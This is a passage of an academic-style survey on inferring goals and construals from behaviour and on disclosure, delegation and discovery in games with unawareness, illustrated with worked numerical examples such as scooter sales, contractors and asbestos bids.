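In the mazes, a wrong goal explained most of the walker's behaviour, but sometimes no goal explains what an agent does. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The driver tends to ignore the ice, which carries no penalty in itself but may make the car slide into something else. A standard inference method was given 100 of these drives and the driver's true rewards. It could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, and adjust the driver's discount and amount of random error.

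Even the best-fitting model matched the simulated driver poorly. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the model crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Observers could treat a fit this poor as a warning that they have the wrong model of how the driver sees the road. They would have had no such warning about Alice, because the standard method gave its wrong answer with high confidence.

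Banerjee and colleagues' method assumes the rewards are known and infers what the driver ignores. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated their habits of attention to ice and cones fairly well but did worse with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver with a habit of ignoring them usually pays attention, so the habit is hard to detect from behaviour. The method also recovered the habits of simulated drivers in traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. Each simulated driver kept one construal for a whole trip, but real drivers may change theirs along the way, for example by starting to notice ice after a skid.

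### Options the actor never considered

An observer may understand what each action does but be wrong about which actions the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

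Freedman and colleagues generated random sets of options for a simulated person and different sets that a robot wrongly attributed to that person. They measured regret, the reward the robot loses by learning from the wrong set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Did the person have the best of all the options? | How the robot's assumed set differed from the person's | Mean regret |
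|---|---|---|
| Yes | It left some options out | 0.04 |
| Yes | It added options | −0.04 |
| Yes | It did both | −0.001 |
| No | It added options | 0.228 |
| No | It did both | 2.059 |

An observer makes the most harmful error by crediting people with a better option than any they had while overlooking some that they rejected. Suppose a traveller who likes short, cheap journeys knows of only two coaches. One takes five hours and costs £40, and the other takes six hours and costs £45. The traveller takes the first. If the observer thinks the alternatives were a three-hour train for £30 and a two-hour train for £20, the traveller seems to prefer long, expensive journeys, having chosen the slowest and most expensive of the three. Adding the six-hour coach to the observer's list would weaken this inference, because the traveller turned down something even slower and more expensive.

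Regret in a typical run was much lower than the mean. The median was zero in every row of the table, and one of the 24 runs in the last row accounts for about half of that row's mean.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which is more likely to include the options that the person rejected. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In another of their simulations, the person considers only routes that end at a particular square, while the robot's set contains all of those routes and one better route that ends elsewhere. The robot's regret is still 0.666. Leaving out the option that the person picks is a less dangerous mistake, because the robot then observes a choice outside its assumed set and can fall back on some safe behaviour.

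### Can behaviour reveal both goals and construals?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they pursue it. They call whatever turns a goal into behaviour a planner, and it includes the person's biases and false beliefs. A construal would be part of it. Any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Take the assistant that deleted the stale files. At least three explanations fit everything it does:

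- It wants to delete stale files and is perfectly good at getting what it wants.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- It wants to keep stale files and always does the worst thing for that goal.

Since all three predict the same actions in every situation, watching the assistant for longer won't reveal which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response, doesn't separate them either, because each is little more than a description of the behaviour and so about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both a goal and its planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so simplicity can't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be longer than any of the three.

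They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these already, since they often agree about each other's motives. Rane and colleagues' joint method also depends on such assumptions. It considers only walkers who notice all the notches or none, and it assumes they plan sensibly given what they notice. The objection doesn't refute the method, but it means the data can't justify the list of possible construals.

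Rawat and Rust survey a more limited version of the problem, in which the observer assumes that people plan well but knows neither their rewards nor their beliefs. With ten states and two actions, the observer can learn only ten numbers from behaviour, the probability of choosing the first action in each state, but must infer 20 rewards and 180 numbers describing beliefs about where each action leads. Various assumptions can make up for the missing information.

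Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which leaves only the rewards to infer. This assumption rules out the bike lane case. Economists may also fix the reward of one action in each state, such as doing nothing. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can still match the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

An observer who assumes that an agent's rewards are known can infer its beliefs instead. Researchers have estimated what professional tennis players believe about where to aim their serves, on the reasonable assumption that a server wants to win the game. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar approach for an AI agent that chooses between two treatments. If an observer knows how the agent values the outcomes, they can infer how effective the agent believes each treatment is from the point at which it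 switches between them.

The same approach would work for a version of the file assistant that has the concept of need and loses 10 for deleting a needed file. Suppose an experimenter gradually raises the reward for deleting an unneeded file, and the assistant starts to delete stale files when the reward reaches 2.5. Its expected gain and loss from deleting a stale file must be equal at that point. If q is the assistant's estimate of the chance that a stale file is needed, then 2.5 × (1 − q) = 10q, so q is 20%. This calculation depends on the assumption that the assistant cares about these payoffs.

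*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that reliably achieve known goals. An observer can use such an agent's choices to work out how its environment behaves, within a margin of error. But the observer would need further assumptions to recover the agent's own picture of the environment, including the categories it uses.

Observers can also change the environment. If they know how two environments work and the two differ enough, watching a person in both can determine the person's rewards up to a constant. The maze with an open path helped in a similar way, by showing where Alice went when the notches didn't matter. For a person with blind spots, observers would need to know what the person notices in each environment, or find an environment where what the person notices makes no difference.

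Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid modelling the planner. They train a program to predict goals from behaviour, using examples where the goal is already known. If people regularly overlook notches, the program can learn which goals their detours indicate without anybody describing the mistake. This is attractive because explicit models of behaviour are fragile. The paper cites a proof that, in some continuous settings, arbitrarily small errors in such a model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But the method needs people to keep behaving as they did in the training examples, and once walkers learn about the notches, their detours no longer indicate the same goals.

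An AI system can also learn goals from people's judgements of its behaviour, which depend on what they believe it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how much this feedback reveals when the system has a correct model of those beliefs. The feedback can still be ambiguous. For example, if a person sees only how much disk space the file assistant frees up, and never thinks about which files it removed, their feedback will be the same whether or not they value the tax records. The paper shows that the remaining ambiguity depends on the model of the person's beliefs, not on what the person values, so a designer could in principle work out what the feedback could not reveal before collecting any.

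### Predicting what a language model can do

People face a similar problem when they decide which tasks to give a language model. They see it answer some questions and infer what else it can do, usually by treating tasks as related if the same people tend to be good at both. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything, but a user who sees its strengths may trust it with all of mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of the answers that user gets will be wrong. With the first model, the same user might ask only arithmetic questions and get every answer right.

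Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would lead them to do so.

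The changes were partly predictable. A small language model trained on the data was given two pairs of questions, one that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't. It identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. Wrong answers also influenced people more than right ones. The model predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

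People's groupings often didn't match the models' abilities. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about David Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. One character stuck a knife in someone's heart, and the other took away a son's games for skipping school. The model couldn't tell, although in a person the first ability would be good evidence of the second.

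The researchers then used the trained model to predict people's estimates of how eight language models would perform, and scored each language model by how well those estimates matched its actual performance. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca lowest, at 0.466, partly because GPT-4 answered more questions correctly. The researchers also scored the models for a user who would rely on an answer only if at least 99% sure it was right, for whom a wrong answer matters 99 times as much as a right one. On that score, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and Alpaca first, at 0.392.

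Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weak. The score for the cautious user depends almost entirely on questions that the model gets wrong. On those questions, people were about 62% confident in GPT-4 and 61% confident in Alpaca. The estimates also came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and participants saw only one answer before revising their confidence. All eight models are long out of date, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The calculus example still applies to any model whose abilities don't cluster the way a person's do.

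A more cautious observer could work out everything a system might do, given its behaviour so far, rather than make a single prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what AI agents might do when their models of the world are only partly known. The bounds cover every model that fits the observed behaviour and still apply when the environment changes. They don't show which possible behaviour is most likely, so an observer may learn that harm is possible without learning whether to expect it.

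## Disclosure and delegation when one side is aware of more

People who can't infer what they need from someone's behaviour can ask. If the other person can prove what they say, even a refusal to answer may be informative. Suppose sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. Sellers with the best products will prove their quality. Buyers then take silence to mean a product is second-best or worse, so sellers with the second-best products prove theirs too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling and have known the argument since around 1980.

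### Reading silence

Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the argument in a laboratory. The payoffs in the *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* also make a convenient example. Say that a hire shop is buying between one and four scooters. They all have good brakes or all have poor brakes, and their motors are all ordinary or all powerful. A powerful motor is an asset with good brakes and a danger with poor ones. (The scooters are invented, but the numbers come from the experiment.) The shop's payoffs are:

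| Scooters bought | Poor brakes, powerful motor | Poor brakes, ordinary motor | Good brakes, ordinary motor | Good brakes, powerful motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

The shop's best orders, from left to right, are one, two, three and four scooters. The seller wants to sell as many scooters as possible, and can prove any true claim but no false ones.

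If every seller said nothing and the four kinds were equally likely, the shop would order two scooters, which would give it (16 + 32 + 24 + 22)/4 = 23.5 on average. This can't last:

1. Sellers with good brakes can sell three or four scooters by proving what they have, so they do.
2. Silence now means poor brakes. Ordering one scooter and ordering two are both worth 24 on average, so a silent seller might sell only one. Sellers with ordinary motors prove it and sell two for certain.
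3. Silence now means poor brakes and a powerful motor, so the shop orders one.

The shop ends up knowing everything, even though the last seller never said a word.

Real buyers are less suspicious than the unravelling argument assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that sellers in a laboratory often withheld bad news and that buyers weren't suspicious enough of their silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, set out to test another explanation for such results, that sellers don't think through enough steps. So unravelling can stall even when everyone knows which questions matter.

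### A quality the buyer has never thought of

Now suppose the shop has never thought about motors and values every scooter as if its motor were ordinary. The argument still works for brakes, so the shop learns whether they are good or poor. What happens next depends on the seller:

| What the seller has | Does the seller mention the motor? | Sales to this shop | Sales to a shop that had thought of motors |
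|---|---|---|---|
| Poor brakes, powerful motor | No | 2 | 1 |
| Poor brakes, ordinary motor | No reason to | 2 | 2 |
| Good brakes, ordinary motor | No reason to | 3 | 3 |
| Good brakes, powerful motor | Yes | 4 | 4 |

The first seller sells an extra scooter, and the shop's payoff falls from 28 to 16. A shop that had thought of motors would have wondered why this seller hadn't proved that the motors were ordinary. This shop can't wonder about that, because it hasn't thought of motors. Sellers whose motors are ordinary have no reason to prove it either, since the shop already treats them as if they had.

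*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) proves that a seller may keep quality hidden in this way. In the paper's model, even the statement "the motors are either ordinary or powerful" makes the shop aware of motors. The statement rules nothing out, so it would be uninformative in an ordinary disclosure game. In this model, the first seller would lose a sale by making it, because the shop would immediately wonder why the seller hadn't been more specific.

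A seller who mentions a characteristic, such as a product's motor, can't make bidders unaware of it again. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) points out that people who become aware of a characteristic have to form some belief about it. It finds that an auctioneer whose bidders already know which characteristics matter should disclose everything about them, if the information is free. Telling bidders about a characteristic they have never considered involves a trade-off between its effect on the highest valuation the auctioneer can expect and its effect on the rents that arise from the bidders' unawareness.

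### If the buyer suspects something

The shop makes its mistake only because it doesn't suspect that it has missed anything. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) makes this assumption explicit in an example where a restaurant customer has never heard of hygiene ratings or anything like them. Nothing in the customer's own view of the situation determines how they respond when the owner discloses no rating, so the model has to specify that response separately. The paper assumes that the customer's beliefs stay the same, so unravelling fails.

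A customer with some awareness of unawareness might respond differently. Suppose the shop has learned that the brakes are poor and gives probability r to some further defect, which it can't name but guesses would be as bad as the powerful motor. Ordering one scooter is then worth 20 + 8r, and ordering two is worth 32 − 16r. The shop cuts its order to one only if r is above one half; otherwise its suspicion changes nothing. When the shop does cut its order, sellers with ordinary motors lose sales by staying silent, so they bring up motors themselves and prove that theirs are harmless. Unravelling then starts again, unless the shop comes to suspect some other defect it can't name.

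Aware buyers can also protect unaware ones. Suppose a product has a mild side effect. A buyer who knows that side effects are possible buys one unit if the firm says nothing, because she fears a severe one, and two if the firm discloses that the effect is mild. A buyer who has never thought of side effects buys three units if the firm says nothing and two if it discloses. If a fraction u of buyers are unaware, the firm sells an average of 1 + 2u units per buyer by staying silent and 2 by disclosing, so it discloses only when u is below one half. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) studied markets of this kind and likewise found that disclosure is less likely when a larger share of consumers are unaware. Better ad targeting leads to more disclosure, because the firm can inform wary customers without alerting the rest. A rule that forces the firm to inform everyone makes unaware consumers better off,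 provided that it doesn't keep the firm out of the market.

### Why unravelling needs caution

Unravelling also requires that the buyer not be blindly optimistic. A shop that had thought of motors could hear nothing from the seller, still believe it was facing the best type of seller, and order four scooters. Ordinary rationalizability allows this belief, because a seller who expected it would have no reason to prove anything.

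Prudent rationalizability, the solution concept that Heifetz and colleagues introduce, rules it out. At each round of reasoning, players must give positive probability to every strategy of the others that has survived so far and fits what they have seen. In the scooter example, the first rounds go as follows:

1. The shop orders four scooters if it sees proof of the best kind. If it hears nothing, any order from one to four is a best reply to some cautious belief.
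2. The best seller has to allow for all these responses, so silence would sell fewer than four on average. The best seller therefore provides proof.
3. The shop concludes that a silent seller doesn't have the best kind, and orders at most three.

The second-best seller now reasons as the best one did, and so on down the quality levels. After seven rounds, a silent seller can expect an order of exactly one scooter. Heifetz and colleagues prove the same result for any finite number of quality levels. Equilibrium theories give the same outcome when players already predict each other correctly.

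Caution also matters when you decide whether to make an opponent aware of an action. Suppose the action would be very bad for you, and the opponent would be indifferent between it and one they already know. You can mention it under ordinary rationalizability, firmly believing they won't choose it, but not under prudent rationalizability, because you have to allow for the chance that they will.

*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) uses infinitesimal probabilities to explain how players can be sure that others are rational and yet rule nothing out. These probabilities are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so players can treat a foolish strategy as infinitely less likely than a sensible one without treating it as impossible. De Vito proves that, in games without unawareness, the resulting theory matches that of Heifetz and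 colleagues. It also gives the same answer as repeatedly deleting every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

### The experiment

Li and Schipper's participants played 16 rounds as buyers or sellers. In the first 15 rounds, a good had quality 2 or 3, and the seller's message had to include the true number but could be as vague as "2 or 3". In round 16, the good also had a feature, a or b, which corresponded to the motor.

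In the control treatment, buyer and seller both learned about the feature before the seller chose a message, while in the unawareness treatment only the seller did. Two of the seller's ten possible messages, including "2 or 3", left the feature out, and the buyer saw the same kind of screen as in earlier rounds. The other eight mentioned the feature, so the buyer saw the full payoff table. Buyers in the Chinese sessions could earn up to 40 yuan in a round, and participants were paid their earnings from one randomly chosen round plus a fee of 10 yuan.

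The theory predicts that information will unravel in the control treatment but not in the unawareness treatment, and the results agreed. But Li and Schipper found that sellers' silence was not the main reason information failed to unravel in the unawareness treatment. Some sellers naively mentioned the feature when they should have left it out, which confused the buyers who heard about it. The experiment therefore supports the predicted outcome much more strongly than the theory's explanation for it.

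Some of the confusion, and so some of the difference between the treatments, may come from how much time and help buyers had with a complicated payoff table. Buyers in the control treatment could study the new table while they waited for a message, and their instructions explained that any mention of the feature had to include the true one. Buyers in the unawareness treatment first saw the table alongside the message and had to decide on the same screen. In one of the two Chinese samples, that screen didn't remind them that the message had to include the truth. However, a real customer who hears about a new danger at the till is in much the same position.

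### Which options an agent reveals

An agent who knows more options than the person in charge can influence what that person permits. Suppose a client hires a contractor to deal with a fault that could equally well be minor, moderate or severe. Only the contractor will be able to tell which. The client decides beforehand which kinds of work to allow, and the contractor then chooses among them. The client's losses are:

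| Fault | Patch | Refurbish | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Moderate | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Severe | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The contractor agrees that patching is best for minor faults, but in the other two cases prefers to replace, then to refurbish. A client who knows all three options allows patching and refurbishing but bans replacement, which gives an average loss of 2/3. If the client allowed everything, the contractor would replace after moderate faults too, and the average loss would be 1.

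Now suppose the client has thought only of patching. If the contractor mentions both other options, the client bans replacement. If the contractor mentions only replacement, the client allows it, because the average loss is 1 with replacement allowed and 16/3 with patches alone. The contractor therefore reveals the extreme option, hides the middle one, and does the work it prefers in every case.

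Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni analysed the general version of this problem in 2024. According to Francetich and Schipper's summary in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), the agent reveals only extreme actions. Hiding moderate options means that the principal (the person in charge) loses more by restricting the agent. In the example, both the client and the contractor do better than if the contractor said nothing. The client's average loss falls from 16/3 to 1. Full disclosure would have reduced it to 2/3, but the contractor does better by not disclosing everything. In 2021, Lei and Zhao studied principals who are unaware of some contingencies. They also found that the agent reveals only some of them, and that principals with larger gaps in awareness delegate a large set of projects.

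A suspicious client could ban replacement and wait for the contractor to suggest something else. The contractor would then mention refurbishing, which is better for both of them than patching everything. But if no other option exists and the client can't lift the ban, the client is left with patches. If q is the probability that a middle option exists and is as good as refurbishing, the client's average loss under the ban is (2/3)q + (16/3)(1 − q). This is below 1 only if q is above 13/14, so the client would have to be about 93% sure that such an option exists.

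The principal can also be the side that is aware of more. An employer who tells a worker about a better way to do the job may get better work. But the employer doesn't need to pay the worker to avoid an action the worker has never thought of, and may lose that saving by mentioning it. An insurer may likewise mention some risks in a contract and leave out others.

### Buyers who haven't thought of some costs

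Francetich and Schipper study a principal who buys from an agent without knowing what each unit costs to produce. The principal offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a total payment, and the agent picks one or rejects them all. This is called screening because a suitable menu leads agents with different costs to pick different contracts. Before the principal writes the menu, the agent may point out that other costs are possible. The agent can do this without claiming to have one of those costs, a claim the principal would have no reason to believe.

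In Francetich and Schipper's example, the possible costs are 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99 per unit, and the principal has thought of only the first two. To calculate the menus, suppose the first unit is worth 6.5 to the principal and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. Suppose also that payments are whole numbers and that the principal considers all known costs equally likely.

| Agent's cost per unit | Contract if the agent says nothing | Agent's profit | Contract if the agent mentions 2.99 | Agent's profit |
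|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 units for 10 | 4.06 | 6 units for 12 | 6.06 |
| 1.99 | 4 units for 8 | 0.04 | 4 units for 10 | 2.04 |
| 2.99 | None worth accepting | 0 | 2 units for 6 | 0.02 |

The agent with the highest cost gets no business unless it discloses that costs can be that high. The other two also want to disclose this, because they gain an information rent, the extra profit an agent earns by being able to pretend to have higher costs. Once the menu includes a contract for the most expensive agent, the principal has to pay the other two enough to stop them from taking it, though their quantities stay the same.

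If the principal instead knows about costs of 1.99 and 2.99 but has never thought of 0.99, no agent will mention it, because disclosure lowers every agent's profit, even for those whose own costs are higher. By the same calculation, agents with costs of 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99 earn 8.05, 3.05 and 0.03 under silence, but only 6.06, 2.04 and 0.02 after disclosure.

Francetich and Schipper prove that both patterns hold more generally, with one exception. With more than three possible costs, agents with low costs may no longer want to mention higher ones, because the principal may then decide that the agent probably has a high cost and stop designing a contract for agents with low costs.

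These results depend on how the principal revises beliefs. Francetich and Schipper use a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which learning of a new possibility leaves the relative likelihood of the old ones unchanged. If costs of 0.99 and 1.99 were equally likely before the principal heard of 2.99, they stay equally likely afterwards. The rule doesn't apply to a cost that the principal can now rule out because an agent with that cost would have kept quiet.

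Agents with high costs have a reason to complain if the menu leaves them out, so the principal can learn about those costs without suspecting that they exist. Staying silent about low costs works only if the principal doesn't suspect that they exist. A suspicious principal might take silence as a sign of low costs and offer less, but would struggle to decide how much less without knowing the undisclosed cost.

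### Pooling what everyone is aware of

When there are several agents, one may be able to point out something another has missed. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard way to reach an efficient decision among people with private information. Everyone reports how much they value each outcome, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each person's payment depends on how their report affects the others. Each person then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. But people can't report how much they value something that hasn't occurred to them.

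In a reverse second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins a contract and receives the second-lowest bid. The contract can go to a bidder with higher costs if that bidder is unaware of some of them. Suppose two contractors bid to repair a roof that contains asbestos, which only the first has thought of. The job will cost the first contractor 11, including 1 for dealing with the asbestos. The second expects it to cost 9, but the asbestos will add 4. They bid 11 and 9, so the second contractor wins, receives 11, spends 13 and loses 2. The repair also costs 2 more than if the first contractor had done it.

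Kym Pram and Burkhard Schipper's solution is to let people revise their reports:

1. Each agent reports values or costs for everything they are aware of.
2. A mediator combines all the possibilities that appear in the reports and describes them to everyone.
3. The agents elaborate their reports to cover the new possibilities.
4. The mediator repeats this until nobody wants to add anything, then chooses the best outcome and sets payments based on VCG.

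In the example, the second contractor learns about the asbestos and raises its bid to 13. The first contractor wins, receives 13 and makes a profit of 2. It had good reason to mention the asbestos because the asbestos was a bigger problem for its rival.

Pram and Schipper prove that their mechanisms reach an efficient outcome given everything that any agent is aware of, if each agent's value depends only on their own information and payments simply add to or subtract from that value. The mediator doesn't need to know any of the possibilities in advance. Their procurement auction also balances the budget and leaves nobody worse off for taking part. Foo and Schipper call the guarantee "conditional dominant strategies", meaning roughly that honesty is best at every stage whatever the others do later. Agents therefore don't need to suspect they have overlooked anything or guess what others know.

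The guarantee covers only what somebody has thought of. If neither contractor had considered asbestos, the auction would be efficient given what they were aware of but could still choose the wrong contractor. The guarantee is also only about efficiency. How to design the most profitable mechanism for the principal remains an open problem when there are several agents.

A rival proposal by Herweg and Schmidt relies on a neutral arbitrator to settle claims about design flaws. Nobody has to describe the flaws in advance, but the arbitrator must be able to verify them afterwards. Francetich and Schipper note that in practice the parties to construction contracts often still disagree at that point. A decision maker with a single expert can't use pooling but can proceed in rounds. In Evan Piermont's scheme, the expert can raise a new contingency in each round, and the decision maker can then use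 it to propose a new contract.

### Words that only one side understands

In the models so far, a seller can prove a claim and the buyer understands it. Economists call messages cheap talk if they prove nothing and sending them doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs. Such messages are useful only if listeners can work out what they mean. In *Language Barriers* (2013), Andreas Blume and Oliver Board study people who want the same outcome but don't know which words the other can use and understand.

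Suppose half of all roads are icy and half are merely wet, and one local in five doesn't know the word "icy" in the driver's language. Those locals call every road "wet". A driver who hears "wet" should then put the chance of ice at (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or one in six. The word carries information about both the road and the speaker's vocabulary. Blume and Board show that this mixing can be part of the best possible use of a language, because a speaker with few words does better to use one of them more broadly than to say nothing useful.

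The driver in this example knows that some people lack the word, so the driver faces ordinary uncertainty. A driver who had never considered that possibility would conclude from "wet" that there was certainly no ice, and the locals who lacked the word would seem to have lied.

In Jeanne Hagenbach and Frédéric Koessler's *Cheap Talk with Coarse Understanding* (2020), it is the speaker who doesn't understand some of the available messages. The speaker expects the same average response to all of those messages, much like Jehiel's players who use one expectation for a whole analogy class. This can make talk more informative. Suppose sellers who always want to make a sale have memorised two foreign phrases without knowing which one impresses buyers. Half the sellers have good products and use the first phrase, and the other half have bad products and use the second. Buyers have noticed the pattern,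 so they always buy after the first phrase and never after the second. Sellers know only that the phrases work half the time overall, so they have no reason to switch. If they learned what the phrases meant to buyers, they would all use the first one, and buyers could no longer use it to tell good products from bad.

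## How players discover and repair a mismatch

Players who have overlooked something may discover it by playing. Such a discovery adds a possibility that the player had never conceived of, whereas learning, in the usual sense, rules out possibilities the player already had in mind. The next time the players meet, they are therefore in effect playing a different game. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that most solutions proposed for games with unawareness ignore this, so they can describe behaviour that could occur the first time a game is played but not again.

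### A solution that lasts one round

In Schipper's first example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. The agent has three ways of doing it, but she has thought of only two and doesn't suspect a third. Suppose she gets 5 from doing the job herself and 6 or 7 from the two ways she knows. She delegates, because delegating looks better whichever of the two she expects. The agent then picks the third way, which is better for him than either of the others. He gets 10 and she gets 0. (Only the 10 and the 0 are Schipper's numbers.)

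Every solution concept proposed for such games predicts this outcome. But in an equilibrium, players are normally supposed to have learned what the others do and have no reason to change. This outcome can't be an equilibrium in that sense, because the principal has now seen the third action and will do the job herself next time.

Schipper models the change as a sequence of games:

1. The players play the current game.
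2. Each player's view expands to include everything they became aware of along the way. Nobody forgets anything, and what they can observe about past moves stays the same.
3. They play the resulting game, called the discovered version, and the cycle repeats.

A discovery process consists of this sequence and a rule for how each player behaves in every game that might arise. A game is self-confirming if play in it reveals nothing new, so the next game is the same. Every discovery process ends in a self-confirming game, because players never lose awareness and a finite set of moves allows only finitely many games. In the example, the process reaches a self-confirming game in one step.

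Self-confirming equilibrium ordinarily requires only that players choose best replies to beliefs that fit what they observe. Schipper also requires each player's awareness to stay the same along the path play actually takes.

The original delegation game has no such equilibrium, because any rational play changes what the principal is aware of. Schipper's main theorem is that players who start from any finite game with unawareness can reach a self-confirming game through a discovery process in which they always use rationalizable strategies. By the same theorem, this game has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

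The theorem assumes that players care only about their payoff in the current game, so they never experiment or teach each other for the sake of later games. It also assumes that they know their own payoff once a game ends. Schipper admits that people don't always know the payoff of a discovery, since Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays without realising at first that they were harmful.

### When nothing reveals the gap

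Players in a self-confirming game can still see different games. In Schipper's second example, the principal has an extra action that the agent has never thought of. Suppose that once he has done the job in one of the ordinary ways, she can invite him to bid with her for a larger contract, which would be the best outcome for both. He doesn't foresee the invitation, so he takes his secret action as before. She discovers it and stops delegating, so he never hears about the joint bid and both permanently miss the best outcome.

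The principal now understands the whole situation, including what the agent is missing. She would gain by telling him, but the game has no move that lets her. In other games nobody would gain by mentioning what is missing, for example when no sensible player would use the missing action.

Suppose instead that the agent had done the job the ordinary way by mistake. The principal would have proposed the joint bid, and the agent would have learned of it. He would then have had no reason to use his secret action against her, so she would never have discovered it, however long they worked well together. Smooth cooperation is therefore poor evidence that two players understand the game in the same way.

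Players can sometimes close a gap in awareness by using an option that others have overlooked. Suppose two players want to choose the same one of two options, B or S. The first player gets 3 and the second gets 1 if both choose B, and the reverse if both choose S. The first player can also stay out and take 2. If the second player knows this and sees the first come in, the second can infer that the first intends to choose B, because nobody would give up 2 to get 1. A second player who has never thought of staying out can't make this inference. If they play twice, the first player can stay out in the first round, which makes the second player aware of the option, and then come in and get 3 in the second round.

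Suspicion can also lead to a discovery. In another of Schipper's examples, two players always receive the same payoff. One of them can stop at once, for 4 each, or continue, which seems certain to give 3 each. Stopping looks better, so this player never discovers a useful action that the partner would have taken later. A player who suspected that continuing might lead to something good could continue and find it. As with Halpern and Rêgo's virtual moves, the decision then depends on the player's guess about its value.

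### What to believe after a discovery

Once the principal knows about the third action, she has to decide how likely it is, and Bayes' rule doesn't tell her. The reverse Bayesian rule that Francetich and Schipper use comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. If π₀ is a person's probabilities before the discovery and π₁ their probabilities afterwards, then for any two events E and F that they already had in mind,

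π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Suppose the principal had given the two familiar actions probabilities of 60% and 40%. If she now gives the new one 50%, the others fall to 30% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't determine the 50%, and this can be a serious gap. If the file-clearing assistant came to understand need, the rule would preserve its old ratio of stale files to recently opened ones. But it wouldn't help the assistant work out how many stale files are needed, which it has to know before it deletes any.

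Another objection is that how people discover something can be evidence about other things. Suppose the principal thinks the agent is equally likely to be careful or hasty. If she reads about the third action in a general handbook, she has no reason to change that view. If she discovers it because the agent used it, and hasty agents use it 80% of the time and careful ones 20%, she should now think he is four times as likely to be hasty as careful. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles such cases in two steps. People first extend their old beliefs to the new possibilities, keeping the ratios, and then update on what they have observed. Somebody who asked the principal for her beliefs only before and after both steps would see the ratio change and might wrongly conclude that she had broken the rule.

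The original theory also leaves out people who expect surprises. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) lists later papers by Karni and Vierø that extend it to cover this awareness of unawareness. If the principal had reserved 10% probability for something she hadn't thought of, she could give that 10% to the new action and leave her other probabilities unchanged.

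In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in experiments where participants encountered something unforeseen. They found no systematic deviation from the rule when the changed world still contained elements of the old one. This doesn't show that each person followed the rule, since individual errors in opposite directions could cancel out. When participants had reason to think that the whole regime might have changed, they eventually switched to a completely different model. The 2020 version, *Reverse Bayesianism*, also reports that people didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. The rule therefore seems to describe people fairly well when they add a possibility to a model they still trust, but not when the discovery makes them doubt the model.

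### Learning a concept from an expert's corrections

A player can learn a missing concept from an observer who already has it, instead of having to discover it by luck. *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides, 2019) describes a program that starts without some of the actions and variables it needs and learns them partly from an expert's remarks.

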